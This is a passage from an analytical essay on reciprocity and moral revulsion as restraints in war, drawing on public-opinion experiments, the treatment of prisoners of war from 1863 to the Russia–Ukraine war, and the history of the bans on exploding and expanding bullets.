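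Wallace, in *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators?*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In surveys from several countries during or after armed conflict, people who had been exposed to international law were significantly less likely to support wartime abuses. This is a correlation, and people who know the law may differ from their neighbours in other ways. It is also compatible with Chu's result, because knowledge of the law could reduce support for abuse overall and still make people see the enemy's violations as a release from the agreement.

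Most of this research concerns nuclear weapons, which many scholars regard as the clearest example of a taboo. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published an experiment in which Americans chose between nuclear and conventional strikes on an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria. They found only a weak aversion to nuclear use, and support rose when the nuclear strike was more likely to work. According to Allison and colleagues, the people who objected did so mainly because they feared setting a precedent that would lead to nuclear strikes on the United States. That motive is closer to diffuse reciprocity than to revulsion. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, published in 2017, Sagan and Valentino reported that a majority of Americans would have backed a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved the lives of 20,000 American soldiers.

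In a more recent experiment, Allison and colleagues found much stronger aversion. In January 2023, 1,046 American adults each judged ten pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. The researchers randomly varied the weapon, the chance of success and the scale of the casualties, so they could estimate the weapon's effect with the other two held constant. Casualties mattered most, but participants also cared about the weapon. They liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and, last, nuclear weapons. Even when a nuclear strike had a 95% chance of success and the alternative only 65%, participants chose the alternative 76% of the time.

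Allison and colleagues offer two reasons for the contrast with 2013. Their participants had several non-nuclear weapons to choose from, and the nuclear option was sometimes less effective. Another difference is that China and Russia, unlike al-Qaeda, can retaliate with nuclear weapons. A person who feared retaliation would have avoided the nuclear option even if the strike itself caused no more casualties, so the result is harder to attribute to moral revulsion. The dislike of cluster munitions is better evidence of revulsion, since Americans at home would have little reason to fear retaliation with them, but that effect was much smaller.

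### Whether the surveys change the opinions they measure

Some critics think that experiments of this kind encourage the attitudes they find. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020) tested this in *Breaking Bad?* by experimenting on the surveys. Asking Americans for their preferences about war crimes left them with a poorer understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations in war. Telling people about earlier findings could also increase support for war crimes. An interviewer who offers killing civilians as one of several options may imply that it is a legitimate choice.

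OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* points out that the Iran survey's fictional news story didn't mention the Geneva Conventions before inviting people to endorse a war crime. Carpenter and Montgomery re-examined the question and found that Americans care deeply about protecting civilians. UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university, called the original finding "highly misleading". In *The Trump Taboo Test*, Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such scenarios lack real political stakes. They built their own experiment around statements Donald Trump actually made about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election.

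These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages. But a reminder of the Geneva Conventions also influences the answer, and there is no neutral way to describe a war. The scenarios also tend to give restraint bad consequences. In one from Chilton's *Using Experiments to Study the Influence of International Law*, rebels shelter among civilians, and the American president must decide whether to keep bombing. Stopping lets the rebels overthrow an allied government, while continuing saves that government but kills civilians. Participants therefore have to make the kind of comparison that, according to Tetlock, people with a sacred value refuse to make.

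The criticism also counts against revulsion as a safeguard. If a short questionnaire can weaken people's opposition to war crimes, a government with months of speeches and news coverage can probably weaken it more. *Breaking Bad?* therefore lends some support to Nagel's guess about officials.

These surveys are weak evidence of how states behave. Allison and colleagues cite evidence that poll results can change politicians' views on international issues and that public resistance makes officers wary of recommending force. But politicians can also shape public opinion. When the Biden administration sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, a plurality of Democrats came to support the decision while most Republicans opposed it, a split that probably had more to do with party loyalty than with the weapon. None of the survey participants was under attack, and voters have little power over an autocracy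 or a secret programme. The poor record of democracies without a ratified treaty is also hard to explain if voters' moral feelings are a strong restraint on their own.

### Moving the victim or the act outside the norm

People tend to abandon an abhorrence norm by deciding that it does not protect a particular victim. They seldom decide that the act itself is acceptable. The ban on crossbows protected only Christians, so a crusader could shoot a Muslim without violating it. Appeals to civilisation have the same weakness. A government that restrains itself in order to be civilised can exempt people it considers uncivilised, as Britain did when it defended expanding bullets for colonial wars. Fear of retaliation does not protect such victims either if they cannot retaliate.

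The other method is to rename the act. *Measuring Support for Torture* explains that a survey question about depriving prisoners of sleep measures support for torture only if the respondent thinks sleep deprivation is torture. Someone can therefore approve of the technique and sincerely oppose torture. *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* summarises surveys from 2001 to 2009 in which Americans were most willing to accept sleep deprivation and least willing to accept waterboarding, sexual humiliation or electric shocks. American officials used this kind of distinction after 2001, when they called their methods enhanced interrogation.

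Familiarity can also weaken revulsion, without any deliberate renaming. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits using tear gas against enemy soldiers, but Allison and colleagues doubt that such use would shock the public, because police may lawfully use it on civilians. They suspect that expanding bullets, which Americans can buy in large shops, would not shock the public either.

Tetlock found that people will also accept a forbidden trade if someone presents it as a choice between two sacred values. Many people find selling human organs less offensive once they hear that it would save patients' lives. Defenders of torture use the same argument when they describe a prisoner who knows where a bomb is hidden. They weigh the prisoner's suffering against the lives of children, and a person who refuses to consider that comparison can seem callous.

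Renaming the treatment of prisoners does much less to prevent retaliation. The enemy whose soldiers suffer the treatment has no reason to accept the captor's description, and may treat the prisoners it holds the same way.

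## What happens when the enemy breaks the rule: prisoners of war

When two armies hold each other's soldiers prisoner, each can immediately retaliate in kind if the other breaks the rules. The protection of prisoners should therefore work well as a reciprocity norm. Since 1863, however, governments have removed nearly every condition from the written rule. They now promise humane treatment even to the soldiers of an enemy that tortures its captives, and several wars have tested that promise.

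### How the law lost its conditions

In April 1863, during the American Civil War, the Union army issued a code of conduct drafted by the jurist Francis Lieber. According to Bryan Peeler's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Lieber justified restraint by its mutual benefit, since treating prisoners humanely encouraged the enemy to do the same. The Lieber Code forbade cruelty to prisoners (Article 56) and violence to make them talk (Article 80). But it also made all prisoners liable to retaliation (Article 59), and it allowed no mercy to troops known for killing enemies who surrendered (Article 62).

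Article 58 dealt with the Confederacy's threat to enslave captured black soldiers. Lieber reasoned that the United States could not enslave anyone in return, so it would have to retaliate by killing. The Union seldom retaliated in practice, but a milder reprisal worked in October 1864. When the Confederates made captured black soldiers dig fortifications under fire near Richmond, General Benjamin Butler retaliated by putting Confederate prisoners to work under fire on a canal. The Confederates took the black soldiers out of the trenches, and Butler withdrew his prisoners too.

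The Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 required humane treatment of prisoners (Article 4), but the 1907 convention applied only if every state in the war had joined it. In the First World War, governments often took reprisals against prisoners. In 1917, for example, Germany made British and French prisoners work under shellfire near the front, complaining that the Allies were doing the same to German prisoners. The Geneva Convention of 1929 banned reprisals against prisoners (Article 2). It also bound its parties to each other even if another state in the war had not joined, and required them to respect it "in all circumstances" (Article 82).

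Peeler attributes the break with reciprocity to the horrors of industrialised war and the Holocaust. But the ban on reprisals is older than the Holocaust, and governments had a selfish reason to want it, because reprisals had made their own captured soldiers suffer. An unconditional rule can stop one violation from setting off a long series of them, as a forgiving strategy can in the repeated game.

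The Third Geneva Convention of 1949, which still governs the treatment of prisoners, goes further than its predecessor but keeps a few conditions.

| Article | Rule | Does it depend on the other side? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parties respect the Convention "in all circumstances" | No |
| 2 | Parties apply the Convention to a state that has not joined | Yes, that state must accept and apply it |
| 3 | In a war that is not between states, each side treats captives humanely and does not torture them | No |
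| 4 | Militia members outside the regular army count as prisoners of war | Partly: their own force must obey the laws of war and meet three other conditions |
| 13 | Captors treat prisoners humanely and take no reprisals against them | No |
| 118 | Captors release prisoners without delay once active fighting ends | No |
| 131 | No state may excuse itself or another state from liability for grave breaches, such as torture | No |
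| 142 | A state may withdraw, but not with effect during a war it is already fighting | No |

The Convention is far from an ordinary contract, because Article 131 bars two governments from agreeing to forgive each other's crimes against prisoners. In the terms of *Reciprocity and the Law of War*, Article 13 rules out observational reciprocity by banning reprisals against prisoners, but Article 2 keeps some obligational reciprocity, because a state's duties can depend on whether its enemy has accepted the Convention. That condition hardly matters between states now that nearly all of them have joined. Governments have made more use of the conditions in Article 4, which let them argue that a particular captive is not a prisoner of war.

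### Germany's Western and Soviet prisoners

The 1929 Convention was in force during the Second World War. About 4% of the British and American soldiers whom Germany captured died in captivity. Of about 5.7 million Soviet prisoners, the historian Christian Streit estimates that 3.3 million died, or about 57%. Some other historians put the toll nearer 2.5 million, which would be more than 40%.

Reciprocity offers a simple explanation. Germany, Britain and the United States had all joined the Convention, and each side held soldiers the other wanted back alive. The Soviet Union had not joined, and it held few German prisoners until Stalingrad. Some two million Soviet prisoners had died by early 1942, when Germany still had little reason to fear retaliation against its own men.

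But Germany decided to kill some of these prisoners before the Soviet Union could have mistreated any Germans. In March 1941 Hitler told his generals that a communist was no comrade, before or after the battle. On 6 June, more than two weeks before the invasion, the high command ordered its troops to shoot captured political officers, known as commissars. The officers who drafted this Commissar Order used reciprocity as an excuse, predicting that commissars would treat German prisoners with hatred and cruelty, even though they meant to commit the first violation themselves.

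On 17 July 1941 the Soviet government offered, through Sweden, to observe the Hague rules on land warfare if Germany did the same. Germany did not accept, though a government that cared mainly about its own captured soldiers would at least have explored the offer. In September Wilhelm Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, objected that customary law protected Soviet prisoners even without the 1929 Convention. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel wrote on the memorandum that such objections came from a chivalrous idea of war, whereas this war was "the destruction of an ideology".

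The bargain may not have held. Soviet troops killed many German prisoners in 1941, and Stalin treated his own soldiers who surrendered as traitors, so German leaders could reasonably expect him to do little to help them. These doubts make the offer weaker evidence that reciprocity was available, but they do not explain why Germany let prisoners who could have worked for it starve. Conditions improved somewhat once German officials wanted the prisoners' labour.

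Ideology alone does not explain the figures either. Nazi racial doctrine counted the British as kin, so ideology and reciprocity both predict decent treatment for most British prisoners. They make different predictions for Jews in the British army. In 1941 Germany captured about 1,500 Jewish volunteers from Palestine in Greece and Crete, and most of them survived the war in prisoner-of-war camps. Meanwhile German units were singling out Jewish soldiers among Soviet prisoners and shooting them. Both groups were Jewish, but Britain held German prisoners and had a working agreement with Germany. There were exceptions, such as the American prisoners, many of them Jewish, whom Germany sent to a slave labour camp at Berga in 1945. Still, reciprocity seems to have protected even people the Nazis wanted to destroy, if they fought for an enemy with which Germany was willing to bargain.

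### The shackling dispute of 1942–43

That agreement nearly broke down in the autumn of 1942. The quarrel began with the Allied raid on Dieppe on 19 August, carried out mostly by Canadian troops. German soldiers captured a copy of the plans, which included an instruction to tie prisoners' hands so they could not destroy their papers. Germany threatened to shackle the men it had captured at Dieppe. The British government said it would cancel any such order, and Germany dropped the threat.

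On the night of 3 October, British commandos landed on the German-occupied island of Sark. They captured five Germans and tied their hands, then killed some of them when they struggled or tried to escape. The dispute then escalated within a few days:

1. Germany shackled 1,376 prisoners from Dieppe on 8 October.
2. Britain announced that it would shackle an equal number of Germans unless Germany stopped, and on 10 October British and Canadian guards began doing so.
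3. Germany replied by shackling three prisoners for every German, or 4,128 men.

The British could not win such a contest, because Germany held more British and Commonwealth prisoners than Britain and Canada held Germans. Canada, which guarded many of the Germans, had joined reluctantly and wanted to stop. At a camp in Bowmanville, Ontario, German officers barricaded themselves in and fought the guards for days to avoid being handcuffed. Both sides were now violating the 1929 ban on reprisals, and each could claim that the other had started it.

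Switzerland, which represented the interests of prisoners on both sides, appealed to both governments to stop. On 12 December Britain and Canada removed the shackles without waiting for Germany. Germany demanded a promise that British troops would never again tie prisoners. It kept its prisoners in handcuffs, but its guards enforced the order less and less. Prisoners learned to open the cuffs with the keys from sardine tins, and some guards left a box of handcuffs in the hut each morning. Germany quietly ended the practice in November 1943.

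The retaliation ended only after one side, like the forgiving player in the repeated game, accepted an unequal position for almost a year. The law did not prevent the reprisals, but it gave Canada and Switzerland a standard to appeal to. It also helped that the punishment, though painful and humiliating, was seldom dangerous.

The containment was also incomplete. On 18 October, Hitler secretly ordered his forces to kill captured commandos even if they had surrendered, and cited the tied prisoners among his reasons. Because the order was secret, it could not work as a reprisal and could only satisfy a wish for revenge or remove soldiers whom Hitler feared. After the war, Allied courts convicted several German officers for carrying it out.

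### Vietnam

In the Vietnam War, the United States faced two enemies that treated captured Americans badly, and it responded to each differently. The Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, used retaliation deliberately. After the South Vietnamese government executed a captured bomber in June 1965, the Viet Cong announced that they had killed an American prisoner, Sergeant Harold Bennett. In September, after South Vietnam shot several prisoners in Da Nang, they announced that they had executed two more Americans.

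American officials pressed their ally to stop the executions, and in August 1965 they told the International Committee of the Red Cross that the United States would apply the Geneva Conventions. Commanders later gave prisoner-of-war status to most guerrillas captured in combat, although few met the conditions in Article 4. This supports Peeler's view that concern for captured Americans motivated the policy. The reprisal, though illegal, also seems to have worked, which suggests that banning reprisals has a drawback.

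North Vietnam had joined the 1949 Convention, but with a reservation to Article 85, which keeps prisoners under the Convention's protection even after a court convicts them of crimes committed before capture. It called American airmen war criminals and tortured many of them for information and confessions. The United States held North Vietnamese soldiers, or had handed them to South Vietnam, and could have retaliated in kind, but it did not adopt a policy of doing so. In 1966 North Vietnam threatened to put the airmen on trial, then backed down after American warnings and foreign appeals. Treatment improved markedly in late 1969, after the Nixon administration had begun to publicise the torture and after the death of Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's leader. It is hard to say which mattered more.

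American restraint had limits. South Vietnamese jailers tortured many prisoners, including some whom American troops had captured and transferred. Article 12 requires a state to choose a recipient that will respect the Convention, so the United States still had a duty to the prisoners it transferred. But the transfers made it easier for American officials to keep the rule in their own camps.

### American detention after September 2001

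After the attacks of September 2001, the United States had little reason to expect its enemy to reciprocate humane treatment of prisoners, because al-Qaeda had not joined the Geneva Conventions and was not going to run prisoner-of-war camps. In January 2002 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, argued that setting the Conventions aside would weaken the protection of American troops. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, replied that recent enemies had mistreated captured Americans despite the Convention on prisoners of war, and that terrorists would not follow it in any case. As Peeler points out, both sides assumed that reciprocity mattered.

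On 7 February 2002, President George W. Bush decided that the Geneva Conventions did not protect al-Qaeda members and that captured Taliban fighters did not qualify as prisoners of war. He promised humane treatment as a matter of policy, subject to military necessity. In August, government lawyers advised that an interrogator did not commit torture unless he caused pain like that of organ failure or death. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, the CIA held at least 119 people in its secret prisons. It waterboarded at least three of them, one 183 times.

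The exemption spread beyond the people officials had designed it for. The United States accepted that the Geneva Conventions applied in Iraq, but in 2004 an official panel led by the former defence secretary James Schlesinger found that interrogation methods meant for Guantánamo had spread there. American guards at Abu Ghraib prison also humiliated and beat Iraqi prisoners and photographed themselves doing it. This is better evidence than Nagel had for his guess that a monstrous measure becomes harder to control once officials treat it as an option.

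The United States reversed the policy in stages. In 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court held that Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions covered the conflict with al-Qaeda. President Barack Obama limited all agencies to the army's interrogation methods in 2009, and Congress wrote that limit into law in 2015. But the United States kept Guantánamo open and prosecuted none of the senior officials who had approved the programme.

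Al-Qaeda had not changed its conduct, so specific reciprocity cannot explain the reversal. Diffuse reciprocity and moral objection both can, and people at the time made both arguments. In early 2003 the senior lawyers of the armed services objected to the harsher methods. Some warned that enemies might treat captured Americans the same way. Rear Admiral Michael Lohr, the navy's top lawyer, asked whether the public would find the methods inconsistent with the country's most fundamental values. Peeler writes in his second Lieber Institute essay that *Hamdan* embedded reciprocal restraint in legal doctrine. That is an odd description of a decision based on Article 3, which requires humane treatment whether or not the other side reciprocates.

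### Russia and Ukraine

Evidence from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) shows that fear of retaliation has not restrained both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine. It ought to have done so, because both countries have joined the Geneva Conventions, each holds many of the other's soldiers, and their armies have been fighting since February 2022.

| | Ukrainian prisoners in Russian hands | Prisoners in Ukrainian hands |
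|---|---|---|
| Reported torture or ill-treatment in OHCHR interviews, June to November 2025 | 185 of 187 (99%) | 77 of 137 (56%) |
| Prisoners of war in documented cases of sexual violence, February 2022 to November 2025 | 449 | 48 |
| Documented executions of captives and others unable to fight, February 2022 to November 2025 | 96 | 30 |

These figures come from OHCHR's *Situation of human rights in Ukraine* (2026). Prisoners still held by Ukraine may speak less freely than men who have gone home, so the interviews may understate abuse by Ukraine. The kind of abuse also differs. Freed Ukrainians described electric shocks, suffocation and dog attacks inside Russian prisons, and OHCHR identified 31 staff members, some of them senior, who were directly involved. Prisoners held by Ukraine mainly described being hit with fists or plastic sticks before they reached an official camp.

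Later findings have not narrowed the gap. The United Nations' *UN report details increase in civilian deaths* (2026) reports that by June 2026 OHCHR had verified 129 executions by Russian forces, including at least 16 between mid-November 2025 and January 2026. More than half of the Russian prisoners in its latest interviews still reported abuse. In August a senior UN official told an informal Security Council meeting that OHCHR had also documented 48 deaths in Russian custody, and that abuse by Ukraine was "on a fundamentally different scale". The Straits Times' *Ukrainian prisoners recount torture, sexual abuse while in Russian detention* (2026) reports that Russia's representative called the allegations a disinformation campaign. The UN totals include only cases investigators could verify. Ukraine's human rights commissioner counted 337 executions by the end of 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's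 *Ombudsman* (2026).

Russia has also used criminal law to reclassify prisoners. In the year to August 2026, Russian courts and Russian-installed courts in occupied territory convicted 359 Ukrainian military personnel in politically motivated cases. Most of the sentences in such cases were for terrorism, according to Mykola Myrnyi's *UN reports systematic torture of Ukrainians in Russian captivity and escalating repression* (2026). North Vietnam similarly called prisoners war criminals, and the United States classed some of its captives as unlawful combatants. Each captor professed to respect the rule but denied that these captives were entitled to its full protection.

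While this abuse continued, the two governments regularly exchanged prisoners. An exchange on 26 June 2026 was the 76th, according to the Centre for Journalistic Investigations' *Another 160 Ukrainian defenders have returned from Russian captivity* (2026), an average of about one every three weeks since the invasion. By August, more than 9,000 Ukrainians had come home through exchanges. The two sides often release equal numbers. In October, each released 270 people, according to *Russia and Ukraine Exchange PoWs 270 for 270* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

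In November, at American-mediated talks in Abu Dhabi, Russia and Ukraine agreed to what the Associated Press called the biggest humanitarian release of the war (*Russia and Ukraine agree to a large exchange of prisoners of war*, 2026). By 2 December they had not carried it out. Vladimir Medinsky, head of the Russian delegation, said Ukraine had not supplied its full lists and mainly wanted members of the Azov regiment back (Sputnik, *Russia Handed Ukraine List of 1,175 Prisoners Week Ago*, 2026). Ukraine called the accusation a provocation and said it was ready to exchange prisoners (UNN, *Ukraine responded to Russia's accusations of allegedly delaying the exchange of prisoners of war*, 2026).

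The Geneva rules do not require these exchanges. They oblige captors to send home seriously wounded and sick prisoners during a war, but able-bodied prisoners only once active fighting ends. The exchanges last because each government gets its own people back, and because a side that cheated would lose the next exchange. Each side also needs captives to trade. According to Radio Svoboda's *More than 1,500 Ukrainians have returned from Russian captivity since the start of the year* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelensky has said that Ukraine's operations at the front make exchanges possible.

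An exchange gives a captor a reason to keep prisoners alive but little reason to treat them well, because a starved and beaten man still counts as one in a trade of 270 for 270. The prospect of a trade may improve treatment a little. Former prisoners told OHCHR that conditions were better from March to May 2025, which they connected with preparations for the large exchanges that summer. Others had noticed less torture from 2024 onwards, but guards at one colony in the Donetsk region resumed severe beatings of new arrivals that July and reportedly stopped only after a prisoner died. When soldiers shoot a captive on the battlefield, their government loses someone to trade, but the soldiers don't bear that loss themselves.

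### Whether reciprocity still drives practice

Peeler argues in his book and essays that the law abolished reciprocity only on paper. The Conventions ended the old treaty condition that released a party from its obligations after a breach, but states still keep the rules partly because they expect to gain allies, legitimacy or better treatment for their own soldiers. He cites Ukraine, which presents its treatment of Russian prisoners as proof that it is committed to international norms and expects the same from Russia. He also notes that the United States and Britain resisted the 1977 protocols partly because irregular fighters would receive prisoner-of-war status without offering anything in return.

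In *The Humanization of Humanitarian Law* (2000), the legal scholar Theodor Meron took the opposing view, arguing that human rights had transformed the law of war so that it increasingly protects individuals for their own sake and less as a bargain between states. In the same year, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in the Kupreškić case that combatants must uphold the core rules regardless of what their enemies do. Peeler disputes only whether this change in the law also changed why states comply.

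If humanisation has changed how states behave, a state should treat prisoners much the same whether or not the enemy can retaliate, and it should not treat them worse because the enemy breaks the rules. The American reversal fits this prediction, as does the fact that the United States had no policy of torturing North Vietnamese prisoners in return. The February 2002 decision does not fit, and neither do two research findings. Morrow finds that the two sides' conduct matches more closely when both have ratified the relevant treaty, and Chu finds that Americans' support for humane treatment depends on the enemy's conduct.

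Specific reciprocity predicts that captors will behave worst towards enemies who hold none of their soldiers, and that two well-matched enemies will come to treat prisoners similarly. It explains the shackling dispute, the American response to the Viet Cong and the survival of Jewish prisoners from the British army. It fails badly in the present war, where Russia tortures prisoners although Ukraine holds Russians, and Ukraine has not treated its prisoners as badly. It also fails on the Eastern Front, unless one adds Peeler's observation that the worst violations often occur when one side sees the other as undeserving of mutual restraint. That is probably true, but it means that something other than reciprocity determines which enemies are treated reciprocally.

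Ukraine's restraint is the hardest case to classify. It could come from officers' moral commitment, or from the government's dependence on foreign weapons and its need to look different from its enemy. One way to separate these motives is to examine how prisoners are treated where outsiders cannot see. OHCHR found that in 2025 Ukraine kept some prisoners for months in unofficial transit sites, which independent monitors cannot in practice visit, and that guards in one of them beat prisoners. This suggests that concern for reputation accounts for part of the restraint in the official camps. But newly captured men are also held by soldiers who have just been fighting them, so some of the abuse is probably the indiscipline that Morrow calls noise. Most of the executions by Ukrainian forces that OHCHR documented took place in 2022 and early 2023, while Russian forces were still killing captives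 in large numbers in the winter of 2025–26. A government that treated the rule as a simple bargain could have used the Russian killings to justify executing more prisoners.

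## What happens when technology changes: expanding bullets and blinding lasers

Captors can abuse prisoners today in much the same ways as in 1863, so new technology has put little strain on the rules that protect them. Rules on weapons are more vulnerable, because engineers can often produce the forbidden injury with a device the drafters never imagined. Much may therefore depend on how the drafters define what they forbid. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets describes the bullet's construction, while the 1995 ban on blinding lasers describes what the weapon was designed to do. Supporters of both bans argued mainly that the injuries were cruel, so by their stated reasons both are abhorrence norms.

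### How bullets wound

A bullet's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. When it hits a person, it crushes the tissue in its path and throws the surrounding tissue outwards. *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) explains that the damage depends on how much energy the bullet transfers to the body, which can be much less than it was carrying.

The British rifle bullet of the 1890s weighed about 14 grams and could hit a man at close range at about 600 metres per second, carrying ½ × 0.014 × 600² = 2,520 joules. If it passed through him and came out at 500 metres per second, it would keep 1,750 joules and his body would absorb 770. If it spread out and stopped inside him, his body would absorb all 2,520 joules, more than three times as much.

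An expanding bullet is designed to flatten on impact. It has a soft lead core and a harder metal jacket that has cuts in it or leaves the lead exposed at the tip. When the bullet hits, the lead spreads into a mushroom shape, which meets more resistance and slows quickly. Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, cites the surgeon Cuthbert Wallace, who treated such wounds in South Africa. The entry hole looked ordinary, but putting a finger into it often revealed a large, irregular cavity with the ends of broken bone sticking into it. A fully jacketed bullet keeps its shape and may leave the body before doing nearly as much damage.

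### The exploding bullets of 1868

The first modern treaty to ban a particular weapon covered exploding bullets. Several European armies had developed them to blow up ammunition wagons and judge distances by the flash. In 1867 Russia produced a version that also exploded on hitting flesh. Tsar Alexander II then proposed a ban, and in 1868 delegates from sixteen states met in Saint Petersburg to negotiate it.

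They agreed to give up projectiles weighing less than 400 grams that exploded or carried inflammable substances. In the preamble to their declaration, they reasoned that an army needs only to disable enemy soldiers, so it should not use weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable". An ordinary rifle bullet already disables the one man it hits, so an explosion inside him has no added military use. An artillery shell can disable many men at once, and the 400-gram limit kept artillery outside the ban.

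The tsar may have been sincere, but Russia also feared the cost of an arms race. The declaration applied only to wars in which every participant had joined it, so Britain remained free to use exploding bullets in its empire.

Armies later found good uses for small exploding projectiles, firing them at aircraft in the First World War and later at lightly armoured vehicles. Since the Vietnam War, soldiers have commonly fired 40-millimetre grenades that weigh well under 400 grams. These uses violate the wording of the 1868 declaration, but hardly any government has protested. Lawyers now usually read the rule as a ban on bullets made to explode inside a person. Trobec argues that its humanitarian core has survived, because the delegates objected only to adding an explosion to a bullet that would have disabled the man anyway. This reading of the preamble is plausible, but lawyers adopted it after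 armies had changed their practice, and it forbids only a weapon that infantry have little use for.

### The Hague Declaration of 1899

Expanding bullets cause wounds similar to those from exploding bullets. At a conference in Brussels in 1874, Sweden proposed treating the two alike. Most armies then fired soft lead bullets, which flatten easily. According to Trobec, the proposal failed because changing to harder bullets would have cost too much.

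The smokeless powder introduced in the 1880s drove bullets so fast that soft lead needed a hard jacket to withstand the force. The new bullets flew further and straighter, and they tended to leave small, clean wounds, so some doctors called them humanitarian. By the 1890s most European armies had stopped using expanding bullets, for ballistic rather than humanitarian reasons.

British soldiers in India complained that the new bullet went through a charging man without stopping him. In the mid-1890s the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, produced a modified version that expanded. British forces used expanding bullets on India's north-west frontier and in Sudan. Abbenhuis (2026), in *Bullets That Do Not Kill*, describes the outrage that followed, which newspapers fed with vivid reports and pictures of the wounds. The public soon saw the "dum-dum" as a uniquely wicked weapon, although lead bullets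 a generation earlier had also flattened in the body.

At the first Hague Peace Conference, in 1899, the Swiss and Dutch delegates proposed a ban on expanding bullets. The resulting declaration forbids bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those with "a hard envelope which does not entirely cover the core" or one that has incisions.

Sir John Ardagh, the British delegate, said that the British public would never accept a projectile that caused useless suffering. But he argued that jacketed bullets did not protect British soldiers well enough against "savage races", who kept charging after they had been hit. He also objected that the best-known tests, by the German surgeon Paul von Bruns, had used soft-nosed hunting bullets, not the British design. The British surgeon Alexander Ogston added that speed and weight caused most of the damage, so every modern bullet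 was cruel.

Two other British writers, Hamilton and Barker, saw the weakness in the colonial argument. They wrote that if it was permissible to shoot black men with these bullets, it could not be wrong to shoot white men with them. They meant to defend the bullet, but their argument supports banning it everywhere equally well. Even Friedrich von Esmarch, a German surgeon who appealed to the conference for a ban, thought the bullets might be excusable against "fanatical barbarians".

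Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban. Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, objected that nobody had proved the dum-dum needlessly cruel. He wanted the conference to forbid any bullet that did more than put a man out of action, and warned that inventors could get around a ban on one bullet design.

The declaration binds its parties only "in the case of a war between two or more of them", and it lapses if a state that has not joined enters the war. The delegates justified the ban by the cruelty of the wounds but made it conditional on reciprocity. The ban did not protect the Indian and Sudanese fighters whose injuries had caused the scandal.

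Chas shows that national interest was also involved. Few armies except Britain's fired expanding bullets in combat, so the other governments could claim a humanitarian success and deprive a rival of a weapon while giving up almost nothing themselves.

Britain's conduct is harder to explain by interest alone. In October 1899 it went to war with the Boer republics in South Africa. Neither side had joined the declaration, yet the British army went back to its older jacketed bullet. The *Daily Mail* praised the government for this, and almost no British newspaper defended expanding bullets during the war. Defects in the new ammunition may have contributed. The Boers were also white, so the change was consistent with the view that cruel bullets were only for "savages". Still, public objection seems to have restrained a government with no legal obligation to give up expanding bullets.

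Britain joined the declaration in 1907, after dropping its plans to use expanding bullets. Its military delegates argued from reciprocity, advising Britain to join only if everyone did, because they feared facing an enemy whose bullets had greater stopping power.

### The accusations of 1914

When the First World War began, each side accused the other of using illegal bullets. German newspapers said the French fired dum-dums, and Kaiser Wilhelm II complained to the American president. According to 1914-1918-online's *Expanding Bullets* (2015), the evidence against the French was flimsy. The Germans also falsely claimed that part of the British rifle was a tool for breaking the tips off bullets.

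One German complaint was well founded. Britain had issued its officers a flat-nosed, unjacketed revolver bullet known as the "man-stopper". Britain hastily withdrew it from the front after Germany protested officially, but kept other unjacketed revolver bullets in service. Several armies ran short of modern rifles and issued old ones that fired plain lead bullets. These expanded and could cause worse wounds than any revolver bullet, but the belligerents accepted that the Hague rules did not cover them. On the Serbian front, Austro-Hungarian troops had an exploding bullet meant for judging range. The criminologist Archibald Reiss collected photographs and other evidence that they had fired it at people, but it is unclear how often or who approved it.

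The accusations tested the norm, because many soldiers believed the enemy was already breaking it. A norm based only on reciprocity might have collapsed. Some soldiers did file down their bullets, which made the bullets inaccurate and could damage the rifle, but no major army responded by making expanding rifle bullets standard issue. The generals had a practical reason for restraint, however, because their ordinary bullets had become much more destructive.

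### The same wounds from a lawful bullet

Around 1900 France changed to a pointed rifle bullet, and Germany, Russia and Britain followed by 1911. They wanted bullets that flew better, but the new shape also changed the wounds. A pointed bullet is heaviest towards the rear, so it tends to fly tail first. Spin from the rifle's barrel keeps it pointing forwards in air but not in flesh, which is far denser, so it often turns sideways in the body and tears a much wider channel. 1914-1918-online describes the damage as arguably worse than that of a dum-dum. Most people did not understand this in 1914 and often blamed such wounds on illegal bullets.

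Later rifles caused large wounds in another way. The small, fast bullet of the American M16, which came into wide use in Vietnam, often turns sideways at close range and breaks into pieces. Armies treat it as lawful because its jacket covers the core at the tip and has no incisions. The 1899 wording can also be too broad. Since the 1980s, American snipers have fired bullets with a small opening at the tip, which manufacturers leave for accuracy. The jacket does not entirely cover the core, but American military lawyers approved the bullets because they are not meant to expand.

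In 1994 Switzerland proposed replacing the old description with a measurable limit. Its draft would have banned small-calibre ammunition that released more than 20 joules per centimetre over the first 15 centimetres of its path through the body, a limit of about 300 joules in all. A laboratory could check this by firing into gelatine. Governments were busy with landmines and gave the proposal little attention. It might also have ruled out rifles their armies already carried.

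In *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, Coupland and Loye (2003) knew of many alleged violations of the declaration but no proven ones. They write that it could count as an effective treaty by that measure. But they find that following its exact wording does not always prevent the very large wounds it was meant to prevent.

### Why police may use them

Police forces in many countries and hunters use expanding bullets. The 1899 declaration applies only to war, but the difference also has practical reasons. A police officer usually fires a pistol at one dangerous person with bystanders nearby. A bullet that stays inside that person cannot hit anyone else, and one that stops him quickly may spare him further shots. A typical 8-gram pistol bullet travelling at 360 metres per second carries about 520 joules, roughly a fifth of the energy of the British rifle bullet, so an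 expanding pistol bullet can do less damage than a lawful rifle bullet that turns sideways.

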